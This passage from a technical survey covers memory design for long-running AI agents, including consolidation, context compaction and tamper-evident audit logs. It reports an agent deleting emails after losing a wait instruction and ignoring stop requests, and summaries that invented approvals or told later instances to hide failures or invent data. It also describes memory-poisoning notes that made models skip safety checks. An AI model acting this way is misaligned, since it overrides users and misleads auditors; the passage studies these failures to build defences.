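fact store = 0.0437 + N × 0.0013

The full history is cheaper at first because it needs no extraction. After the first question, the provider charges 10% of the normal price for text still in its cache. The fact store becomes cheaper at about the tenth question and is 26% cheaper by the twentieth. If the cache expired before every question, as it might for someone who asks once a day, each full-history question would cost $0.0265 and the fact store would be cheaper from the second question. The formulas assume that the history stops growing, but a working agent keeps adding events, and extracting facts from them adds to the cost of the fact store.

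More text can also make a model answer questions it should decline. Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on LoCoMo in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*. On questions with no answer in the conversation, the full history scored 52.9% and plain retrieval 84.3%. Retrieval used about 650 tokens per question instead of 23,000. On open-domain questions, retrieval scored lower than the full history, at 49.4 against 55.9, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. A model can also score well on unanswerable questions by declining too often. One small model scored over 95% on them and under 10 on questions that combine several facts.

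LoCoMo's conversations average about 16,000 tokens, which any current model can read in one call. So a good score on LoCoMo is weak evidence that a memory system will work for an agent that runs for months.

### Histories that do not fit in the window

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark with conversations of up to 10 million tokens. Standard models lost accuracy as the conversations grew longer. A design that combined episodic memory, recent text and a scratchpad improved average accuracy by 3.5% to 12.7%.

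*SelfMem* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used BEAM to test a design that also suits an auditor. The complete transcript sits in a database that the agent can search but not change. The agent keeps its own notes in a separate workspace, where each edit records its target, content and reason. At 1 million tokens, SelfMem scored 0.454 out of 1, which is low for an agent that makes payments but higher than the 0.320 for plain retrieval, the best of the alternatives. Mem0 scored 0.292 and cost $18.83, against $2.00 for SelfMem.

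*Pull* (2026) tests another way to use a complete history. The model is given a directory of the conversation and opens the parts it needs. On 263 BEAM questions at around 1 million tokens, this method scored 0.464 on an accuracy measure that also has a maximum of 1, while keeping only the most recent text scored 0.299. The directory method used 60% fewer tokens.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest histories, with up to 115 million tokens per question recorded from agents working on websites. The paper's retrieval design keeps three pools: raw observations, events that describe what changed, and notes on how to do things. With all three, it scored 57.0% on the longest histories. Removing the raw observations reduced accuracy most, to 33.5%, compared with 48.4% without the events and 49.9% without the notes.

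A coding agent that searched the raw files directly scored higher still, at 70.1%, but took 140 seconds per question instead of 26. It also ran on a stronger model than the three-pool design, so its lead does not come only from the way it searched.

### Comparing the designs

An agent that someone will audit should have a complete event store that its retrieval step can search. In most of these tests, agents with such a store were at least as accurate as those with extracted facts alone, and often more accurate. A fact store is worth adding if facts change often or depend on one another, as long as it marks old values as superseded instead of deleting them. The full history is a reasonable choice for short projects with a strong model. Ten messages and a profile should not be the only record.

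None of these studies measured privacy exposure or ease of audit, so the last two columns are inferred from what each design stores and sends to the model.

| Design | Accuracy by question type | Cost | Storage | Privacy exposure | Ease of audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history in the window | Mixed questions 22–84%, depending on the model; interdependent updates at most 28% (Fan and colleagues) | Grows with the history; caching cuts the price of repeated text by 90% | Whole history | High: the model provider receives everything on each call | Good while it all fits, but does not show which passage the model relied on |
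| Search over raw events | Historical facts 60–85%; current values 0–10% (Milosevic) or 89% (Zhou and colleagues) | Low: often about 1,000 tokens per question | Whole history and an index | Medium: everything stays in the store, but few passages leave it | Good with a log of what each search returned |
| Extracted facts only | Habits and preferences 62%; mixed questions 49% (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit) | Extraction first, then about $0.001 per question | Small: about 3,000 tokens from 100,000 | Medium: less raw text, but inferred facts can be sensitive | Poor: nothing to check the facts against |
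| Ten messages and a profile | Current values 65–90%; historical facts 25–40%; order of events 20–25% (Milosevic) | Regular rewriting, and about 3 more tokens to read per message | Small: about 45,000 tokens after 15,000 messages | Medium: old messages disappear, but the whole profile goes to the provider on each call | Very poor: both old events and old profiles are gone |
| Complete event store and fact store, both searched | Mixed questions 76–83%, against 73–75% without the raw history (He and colleagues) | Extraction and two searches | Largest: history, index and facts | High in storage: a deletion request has to reach both stores | Best: an auditor can compare each fact with the events behind it |

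## Turning event records into facts without losing the evidence

An agent with both stores relies on consolidation to write new facts and revise old ones. Du gives the example of a user who corrects an agent's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, after which the agent stores "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". No single event states that preference, so the model has to infer it. The supplier's payment terms are simpler, because one email sets the new value. In both cases, the content can change as it is written to the fact store, even without an attacker.

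### Five steps from an event to a fact

Memory products divide the work differently, but most do something like this when the supplier's email of 12 May (E2) arrives:

1. Select: the program picks the events to process, here E2.
2. Extract: a model reads them and proposes a fact, "supplier gives 45 days".
3. Compare: the program looks for existing facts on the same subject and finds "30 days".
4. Merge: a model decides whether the new fact repeats, extends or replaces the old one.
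5. Write: the program saves the result.

Selection fails if the program leaves out an event that matters. Suppose the supplier sends a second email an hour later saying that rush orders stay at 30 days. If a filter skips that email as a routine reply, the stored fact will be too broad, even if every later step works.

Extraction can remove the record of who made a claim. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of histories that differed only in the source of one claim. In one pair, either the user or a third party says that the user lives in Seattle, and both versions can be stored as "The user lives in Seattle". They ran seven sets of consolidation instructions, five of them adapted from memory products, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some stored claims looked more authoritative than their source justified, and the remaining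 combination avoided this only because it stored none of the claims. When the model had to keep the claim, the fault occurred in 55.8% of cases. Instructing it to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%.

The comparison step can miss the old fact, for instance when an earlier entry uses the supplier's trading name, and both figures then stay in the store as current. An existing fact can also influence how the model reads the new event.

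Merging tends to remove detail. *Facts as First Class Objects*, a 2026 paper on storing facts separately from text, points out that compression discards exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases first and keeps the broad pattern. For example, a merge could reduce "45 days, but 30 for rush orders" to "45 days".

If the write step overwrites an old value, it changes the stored memory silently. Some designs limit what the model can change. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025), the model proposes small, separate entries and ordinary code merges them into the store, so an update is less likely to alter other entries.

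### What repeated consolidation did to useful lessons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether models can consolidate reliably when the event records are correct. In their main test, the model had to work out a rule for transforming a coloured grid, such as "recolour the largest object", and write a program that applied it. The puzzles came from six families, and the model received the correct solutions. Its memory held written lessons about when and how to use a strategy. These lessons are less precise than a simple fact such as a payment term, so the error rates probably don't carry over to such facts, but the process of rewriting text is the same.

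The starting point was 19 problems that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. In the one-pass design, the model read all the solutions together and wrote its lessons in a single update. In the streamed design, it updated the lessons after each problem and went through the set repeatedly. With the one-pass memory, GPT-5.4 still solved 18 of the 19. With the streamed memory, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 54%. (The abstract states that it "fails on 54%", but the results in the body show an accuracy of about 54%.)

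The starting score of 100% probably exaggerates the fall, because Zhang and colleagues chose problems that the model had solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. When they repeated the experiment ten times, the scores on the same 19 problems were 70.0% for one pass and 55.8% for streaming. One pass was still better, but by 14 points instead of more than 40.

A larger set of 33 problems, each of which the model solved at least half the time without memory, gives a fairer baseline. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streamed updates and 38.5% after ten. The average fell only slightly after one round because the memory made some problems easier and others practically impossible. At that point, the model failed 11 of the problems in all ten runs, while its accuracy on the other 22 works out to about 83%. A model with a 50% chance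 of solving a problem would fail it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand, so bad luck does not explain the 11.

Newer models showed a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their memory, including the ability to revise and delete entries, and tested each on 50 problems.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
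| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished 10 points below their scores without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its score without memory, so its memory still helped. Each later drop looks somewhat larger than it was because it is measured from the highest of several checkpoint scores. Prompt length did not cause the drops, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the score by less than 4 points.

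### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms, the first of which is grouping experiences that don't belong together. After ten passes over the 19 problems, one memory contained a single lesson, which was to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. This lesson suited one of the six problem families. On a new problem that only required erasing one colour, GPT-5.4 passed all ten test grids without the memory and none with it.

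Another mechanism is overgeneralisation, in which a lesson loses the conditions for applying it and then misleads the agent on similar tasks. After its first rewrite, one lesson still included the property that mattered, "max size". After 50 rewrites, it had become an instruction to maximise "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute. The equivalent for the purchasing assistant would be a fact that began as "45 days" and ended as "payment terms depend on the supplier".

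Lessons can overfit to a narrow run of examples. When all the problems came from one family, accuracy held up on exact repeats but fell sharply on simple variations.

A further experiment restricted what the update step could do. Without memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% on this test.

| What the update step could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the existing ones visible | 50.0% |
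| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the existing ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Nothing: the agent kept the original solutions | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that old mistakes influencing new lessons did more harm than rewriting in place, which they call the most damaging single component. Forbidding edits gained 6.8 points by itself, and hiding the existing lessons gained another 20. Hiding them is not a practical fix, because the model then cannot spot duplicates. With updates in batches of eight, the store grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually overran the context window.

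Deletion helped accuracy, but for an audit it is safer to mark entries as superseded and hide them from the agent, as StateMem does.

### Why not keep only the events?

Raw events accumulate without limit, and storing them does not produce general rules. An agent with three stored corrections to its date format has to find them and draw the same conclusion every time it writes a date. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping episodes cannot be the long-term answer.

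Their results also partly support consolidation. All four models in the first table improved before they declined, and the one-pass memory held up much better than the streamed one. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, streaming scored 17 to 38 points below a single pass over the same records. But consolidated lessons rarely beat the records they came from, though the standard was demanding. Each method had to outscore the best of six ways of using the logs, and this happened in 2 of 28 comparisons across ALFWorld and AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps.

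Larger batches are a compromise between the two designs. After 400 steps, the model scored 43.2% when it had to consolidate after every problem and 59.0% when it saw 32 problems at a time. Letting the model choose when to consolidate did not reliably help. It raised the score with single problems (49.0% against 43.2% for forced consolidation) but lowered it with batches of eight (39.8% against 47.8%) and 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). A builder should therefore set the schedule instead of leaving it to the model.

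### Summaries that the next session takes as its past

Agents also rewrite their records during a task, when the program replaces a history that has outgrown the context window with a summary. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes this process, called compaction, as the default in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Codex prompts the model for a "handoff summary" with decisions, constraints and next steps, then instructs the next model to build on the work already done. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces these instructions. If the program does not save the original history, compaction changes what the agent knows about its task without leaving a record of what changed.

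Instructions can disappear as a result. In February 2026 Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also relies on Yue's report, so it doesn't independently confirm her explanation of the cause.

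An experiment modelled on the incident makes that explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 sessions with a similar instruction. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The instruction survived in only 25 summaries. From their counts, unapproved deletions followed in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was lost and 8% of those where it survived. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with violations from 30 to 13, so a reminder does not replace a permission check in the mail tool.

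Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Wang and colleagues raised this above 90% by having a small model read each user message and maintain a separate list of constraints, which the program attached to the summary.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that repeated compaction can only lose more of the original. Summaries can also contain things that never happened. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) compared summaries by two small open-weight models with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries contained a nonexistent approval, and 1.2% to 2.4% contained a nonexistent restriction. These are probably underestimates, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple rule had flagged.

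In one case, an approver agreed to a rename and then withdrew the approval, but the summary included only the approval. The next instance of the agent carried out the rename in two of four runs, but in none after Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with filler. Removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. False restrictions had no clear effect in the main planned test. Chu also cites OpenAI's finding that some summaries written during training contained instructions for the next instance to hide failures or invent missing data. The rates were 2.15% for one model and 0.27% for another.

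Much of the invented content concerns what to do next. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 26,881 entries in OpenClaw summaries and found no source for 17.9%. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers such as names and numbers, but 67.7% for open to-do items. A to-do item without a source can still be a sensible plan, so these are not all errors. But 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed ended with the agent carrying out a particular summary entry, and only four of those entries had support in the record. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the task as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title.

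Min and Chen check every entry against its source and remove those without one, repeating the check at each compaction because the model invents new entries each time. Their method raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%, but it cannot restore what the summary left out, so an auditor needs the original text for that. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording which identifiers and constraints survived each compaction, together with a pointer to the full transcript and a hash of that transcript. In the prototype, this took about 82 microseconds and 530 bytes per compaction, excluding the transcript.

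### Consolidating the change of payment terms

These results support four working rules: keep the source events, link each fact to them, consolidate at chosen moments and keep the old version.

On 12 May the consolidation step should read E2 from the event store and have no permission to change it. It should never work from a context summary, because, as Shah and Kathrotia warn, a mistaken paraphrase would then become a stored fact. It should not paraphrase existing facts either. The consolidation prompt in *Use and Disuse* (2026) lets the model make its account of past events less detailed with each pass but forbids it to shorten extracted knowledge. That rule is sensible, but having code copy the old facts unchanged is safer than asking a model to do it.

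The new fact should include the number of its source event (1207) and the sentence that changes the terms. A program can check that this exact sentence appears in E2. The check would catch an invented quotation, but it would not detect that a model had mistaken a question for an agreement. Any later merge also has to preserve the link between the fact and its source event.

When the program should turn event records into a fact depends on the kind of fact. A change in a supplier's terms comes from one event, so the program should process it at once, for that supplier only. Waiting for a batch would only leave the old "30 days" in use. A preference such as the date format is inferred from several events and can wait for a weekly batch, grouped by user or supplier so that unrelated records don't mix.

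The write step then adds a fact and closes the old one:

| | Old fact | New fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | Supplier gives 30 days | Supplier gives 45 days |
| In force | 3 March to 12 May | From 12 May |
| Source | E1, the invoice | E2, with the sentence quoted |
| Written by | Consolidation step, with model and prompt version | Consolidation step, with model and prompt version |
| Status | Superseded by the new fact | Current |

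An auditor who asks in August why the assistant paid the 10 April invoice on 10 May can find the 30-day terms and the invoice that supports them. If E2 was only a question, the auditor can mark the new fact as wrong and restore the old terms in a third entry, without erasing the mistaken entry.

The builder can also rebuild the facts from the original events from time to time, in one pass per supplier, and compare the result with the store. At the extraction cost in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, this is affordable for most agents. The rebuilt facts should not replace the store automatically, because the model can make new mistakes on the second reading. A person should check the differences against the events.

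## Making the event record tamper-evident

Comparing a fact with the events behind it is useful only if nobody has changed the events. The database can stop the agent from editing them, but an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can still change almost any row. A tamper-evident log makes such a change visible to someone who later runs a check, though it doesn't prevent the change. Most designs use a fixed way of writing each event as bytes, a chain of hashes, a tree of hashes over each batch, and a copy of the latest hash that an outside party keeps.

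### Fixed bytes and a chain of hashes

A hash depends on every byte, so the program must write the same event as the same bytes each time. Ordinary JSON text allows the fields in any order and allows 30 to appear as 30.0. Either difference changes the hash and raises a false alarm. Joining the fields together can give different events the same bytes, and therefore the same hash. For example, supplier 12 with an amount of 345 and supplier 123 with an amount of 45 both become "12345". *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids both problems with deterministic CBOR, a binary format that has strict rules for field order and numbers.

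Each record then includes the hash of the record before it:

record(i) = event(i) together with h(i − 1)

h(i) = H(record(i))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte output. The first record has no predecessor, so it contains an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Bindschaedler and colleagues trace hash-chained audit logs to a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey on records for computer forensics.

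Suppose the assistant paid the invoice of 3 March on 25 April, 23 days late, and someone wants to hide this by changing the terms in E1 from 30 to 60 days. The table shows three events as if they were consecutive, with invented four-character hashes. E3 is the supplier's invoice of 1 June.

| Record | Content | Previous hash, as stored | Own hash before the edit | Own hash after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
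| E1 | Invoice of 3 March, 30 days (now 60) | 0000 | a3f1 | 5b8e |
| E2 | Email of 12 May, 45 days | a3f1 | 7c02 | 7c02 |
| E3 | Invoice of 1 June | 7c02 | e95d | e95d |

An auditor who recomputes the hashes gets 5b8e for E1, but E2 still contains a3f1, so the check between E1 and E2 fails. The check between E2 and E3 passes because E2 has not changed. The auditor can therefore conclude that E1 was edited.

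A more careful intruder would repair the chain. Writing 5b8e into E2 changes E2's hash to, say, 1d47. Writing 1d47 into E3 changes E3's hash to 90ac, and every check passes again. A program can do this for thousands of records in moments. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, e95d, out of the intruder's reach would notice.

Removing records from the end is even easier. If the intruder deletes E3, the remaining two records still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for biosecurity screening, therefore has the auditor keep both the latest hash and the number of entries. It also offers a chain computed with a secret key, so an intruder who can write to the database but lacks the key cannot repair the chain.

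### Proving one event in a batch of 100

To check E1 against a trusted final hash, an auditor needs every record that came after it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, builds one for an agent's log with two formulas:

leaf = H(0 ‖ record)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The sign ‖ stands for joining bytes, and the leading 0 or 1 is a single byte that stops anyone from passing off an internal node as an event. With four events, the program hashes each one into a leaf, combines the leaves in pairs into two nodes, and combines those into the root. To prove that E1 is in the record, it gives the auditor E1 itself, the leaf of E2 and the node above the other two events. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the root recorded earlier. If someone had changed E1 to 60 days, the two roots would differ.

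In a batch of 100, each level has about half as many hashes as the level below it: 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Each of the seven steps from an event to the root needs one neighbouring hash, so the proof takes about seven hashes, or 224 bytes. Zhang measured exactly this size for a log of 100 entries, and 14 hashes (448 bytes) for 10,000. The proof reveals nothing readable about the other 99 events, so a company could show a supplier one disputed invoice without disclosing the rest of its log.

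The formulas come from *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), a specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Anyone can audit these logs. If the operator issued a signed timestamp for a certificate but cannot later prove that the log contains it, that is evidence that the log is not working correctly. These logs also support consistency proofs, which show that an older version of the log is the unchanged beginning of the current one.

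Agent Flight Recorder makes a tree for each batch and then chains the batches. If M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, the chained root is:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t − 1))

The first batch uses 32 zero bytes in place of the previous root. Removing an entire batch breaks the link to the next one. When a level has an odd number of nodes, the program repeats the last one, so a batch of three events has the same root as a batch that lists the third event twice. The verifier should therefore check the number of events or their sequence numbers as well as the root.

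### Lodging the root with an outside party

An intruder with full access could still recompute everything. Anchoring prevents this by regularly sending R(t) to an outside party, who receives 32 bytes and no event content. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log on the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator, and that an anchor proves only that certain data existed and have not changed since.

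Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places for the root:

| Where the root goes | Whom the verifier must trust |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere outside | The operator |
| A signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key |
| A transparency log | The log's operator |
| A timestamping authority | The authority |
| A public blockchain | That the chain keeps running |

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. This seems right for most purchasing assistants, provided that the people who could edit the log do not also administer the storage. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes timestamping the Merkle roots instead. In the EU, roots timestamped by a qualified provider are legally presumed to be intact. *Mandato* is still a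 design without test results, and Bindschaedler and colleagues tested only the blockchain, so the comparison rests more on reasoning about trust than on measurement.

An intruder can still rewrite events that the program has not yet anchored, so anchoring more often leaves fewer events exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation for 100 anchors on a test network and projected the price. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave 100 seconds between anchors. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to $22.95.

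An assistant that logs 50 events a day would take two days to fill a batch of 100, so it should close batches on a fixed schedule instead. At the same projected price, anchoring every hour would cost about $20 a year.

### What each layer detected

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the layers on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, which they changed at ten positions, including the last two. A forked history is a second version of the log that starts the same as the original and then diverges.

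| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deletion | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forked history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

None of the layers raised a false alarm. The bare chain missed an edit or deletion only at the last event, because no later record contained that event's hash. Reordering the last two events still broke a link. The Merkle batches caught the changes that the bare chain missed, because the program had already stored the hash of every event when it sealed the batch. In a running agent, however, the newest events are in a batch that is still open, so the Merkle batches don't protect them until that batch is sealed.

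Detecting a fork requires anchoring because each version is a valid log. Suppose the company shows its auditor a log in which the supplier's email of 12 May changes the terms to 45 days, and shows the supplier a log in which that email never arrived. Every hash in both logs is correct, so neither reader can detect the fork from their own log alone. But the two logs have different roots, and at most one can match the root anchored in May.

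The high scores for a chain without anchoring apply only when an intruder changes a record without recomputing the later hashes. An intruder who recomputes them in effect creates a fork, which neither the chain nor the Merkle batches ever detected. Protection against an administrator, who could recompute the hashes, therefore requires an anchor or another outside copy of the root.

### Time and storage

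The protection costs little compared with the rest of the agent's work.

| Layers | Median time per event | Storage per event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Fixed fields and CBOR | 6.0 microseconds | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle batches | 48.8 microseconds | 512 bytes |
| With anchoring | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes |

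The abstract of *Agent Flight Recorder* describes the 48 microseconds as added time, but in the measurements it is the total, about 27 microseconds more than plain logging takes. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the program also had to prepare and sign an anchor. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes.

Saving each record safely to disk can take longer than hashing it. Zhang's system, which does both, took a median of up to 1.3 milliseconds per action. That is far less than the roughly 1.2 seconds that Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, measured for one decision by GPT-4o mini.

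The fixed fields took up more storage and didn't detect any tampering, but they made the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct. A query on the right field returned only the correct event.

### Missing events, false entries and a compromised host

An intact log can still be missing events. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which applies to payments as follows. Suppose an assistant made payments A and B with approval and payment C without it, and the log omits C. The log is then identical to that of an assistant that made only A and B. Anyone who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they cannot safely conclude that every payment had approval. Hashing, signing or anchoring the submitted entries does not help,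 because C was never submitted.

An intact log also does not prove that an entry was true when the program wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with the coding agent aider. They gave its harness, the code that runs the agent and writes its log, a hash chain over its records. In 14 runs they made the harness leave out a reply from the model, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

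Records can also be incomplete without any attack. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 19 had gaps, either for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument. Nothing in the saved records showed that entries were missing.

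Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, and another flagged 85% and 42%. A panel of human annotators flagged 37% and 10%.

A log is not reliable evidence of what happened after an intruder took over the machine. The intruder can feed false events to the recorder, which hashes and anchors them like real ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues take this limit from Schneier and Kelsey. Events anchored before the takeover can still be checked, but the auditor needs to know when the takeover happened. The auditor also needs a copy of the log stored elsewhere, because a root can expose a change but cannot restore the original text.

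If the entire log is lost, a surviving copy of the memory may still contain some evidence. In *MEMMARK*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) hide a 40-bit identifier in choices such as which of several equivalent wordings the program stores. They recovered the full identifier from the final memory and the verification data stored with it. The identifier can help show which system wrote the memory, but not whether its contents are true.

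### Checking the log against a second record

The agent must not control its own log, for the same reason that a company separates the people who make payments from those who record them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists two corresponding controls from the US standards body NIST: separation of duties and protection of audit information.

The most useful partial remedy for missing events is a record that another system writes. The purchasing assistant's emails pass through a mail server and its payments through a bank, and both keep their own logs. An auditor should compare the event store with these logs in both directions, to find payments missing from the store as well as payments the bank has no record of, which may never have happened.

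Dai and colleagues tested this approach with a ledger outside the harness, which recorded what passed between the harness and the model and what the agent did to its environment. They fixed all the rules before the runs with GPT-5.5. In those runs, comparing records with the ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, so a builder will usually have to add one.

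A mismatch between a signed log and another system's records still needs investigation. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a signed agent log contains three external emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Sequence numbers can also expose missing events, but only if a component outside the agent assigns them, because an agent that numbers its own events can omit one without leaving a gap. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated tasks, each with its own numbering. If a numbered event later disappears, the gap is visible, but an action that bypasses all five recorders leaves no gap.

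Proof-of-Execution Memory uses a second record to check claims in the agent's own notes. An attacker who can write to the memory might plant a note that the user has already confirmed a purchase, so that the agent skips the confirmation. Rahman and Kim therefore keep a separate ledger, which only the trusted code that carries out actions can write. When a safety step runs, that code adds a receipt:

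m(i) = HMAC(key, action ‖ subject ‖ step number ‖ m(i − 1))

An HMAC is a hash computed with a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot forge a receipt. If the agent tries to skip the confirmation, the program looks for a matching receipt for that purchase and checks that the chain is intact. If it finds no matching receipt, it carries out the confirmation, whatever is written in the note.

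Rahman and Kim tested three models on tasks involving medical records, factual questions and purchases. With no defence, reworded false notes made GPT-4o skip the safety step in 295 of 300 trials and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 133 of 300. With the ledger, no attack succeeded in 300 trials on any of the three models, and the program never blocked a skip that had a valid receipt. The ledger results follow almost directly from the design, since the program ignores the note's wording. They depend on the attacker having no access to the key or to the code that writes receipts.

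The ledger protects only the decisions that a builder connects to it. It also accepts old receipts indefinitely. If the assistant checked a supplier's bank details in March and the supplier changed banks in May, the March receipt would still let the assistant skip a new check. A receipt should expire when the underlying data change.

The receipts also have no field for the outcome. The receipt for a bank-details check that ran and failed could support a later claim that the check was done, so a builder should record the result and require that the check succeeded. Verification time grew with the length of the chain, from about 1.5 milliseconds for 1,000 receipts to 150 milliseconds for 100,000, because the program rechecked the whole chain each time. Rahman and Kim suggest remembering the last verified receipt and checking only newer ones.

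### Erasing personal data from an append-only log

A person may have a legal right to have their data erased, for example under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. But deleting an event from the chain would look like tampering. The usual solution is to encrypt each event's content, store it outside the chain and put only a hash in the chained record. To erase the content, the program destroys the decryption key. The content becomes unreadable, even in backups that contain only the encrypted version, and the chain still passes its checks.

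*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses a similar design that clears the encrypted content but keeps the row, so an auditor can still confirm that the event existed but can no longer read it. A builder should also log each erasure as a new event, because someone could otherwise use an erasure request to hide evidence.

A hash of the unencrypted content can reveal that content if it is short or predictable. For example, a five-digit door code has only 100,000 possible values, so someone could hash each one and look for a match. Agent Flight Recorder has this weakness because its records contain hashes of the unencrypted content. A builder can prevent this guessing by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it and storing that value only in the encrypted copy.

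The program must also be unable to recreate the destroyed key. Agent Flight Recorder derives its keys in two steps with a standard procedure called HKDF:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

This lets the company give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But deleting an event key erases nothing, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch key. By their formulas, anyone with the master secret can recompute the batch key, so that secret has to be replaced too. If erasure requests are likely, it is simpler to give each event or each person a separate random key.

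Even properly destroying a record's key does not erase what a model copied from that record into others. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and let a model write summaries and facts from them. They then erased the messages that contained the secrets and searched all the files using the keys that remained. After ordinary deletion, they recovered details of 70 secrets. When every item had its own key and they destroyed only the keys of the original messages, they still recovered details of 67, because the summaries and facts remained readable.

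Their system, Linera, derives the key of each summary or fact from the keys of everything the model read when writing it:

key of a fact = HKDF(keys of all its sources ‖ a secret value of its own)

If the program makes one source key impossible to compute, every fact that depended on it becomes unreadable, without anyone having to find those facts. Linera left none of the 71 secrets recoverable. When it treated each fact as depending on only the three most similar sources, rather than on everything the model had read, the topics of 13 secrets survived. So erasure can't rely only on the link from a fact to the event it cites.

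This method can destroy a lot of harmless memory. If a fact depends on f messages and users erase a random share p of all messages, the chance that the fact survives is about:

(1 − p)^f

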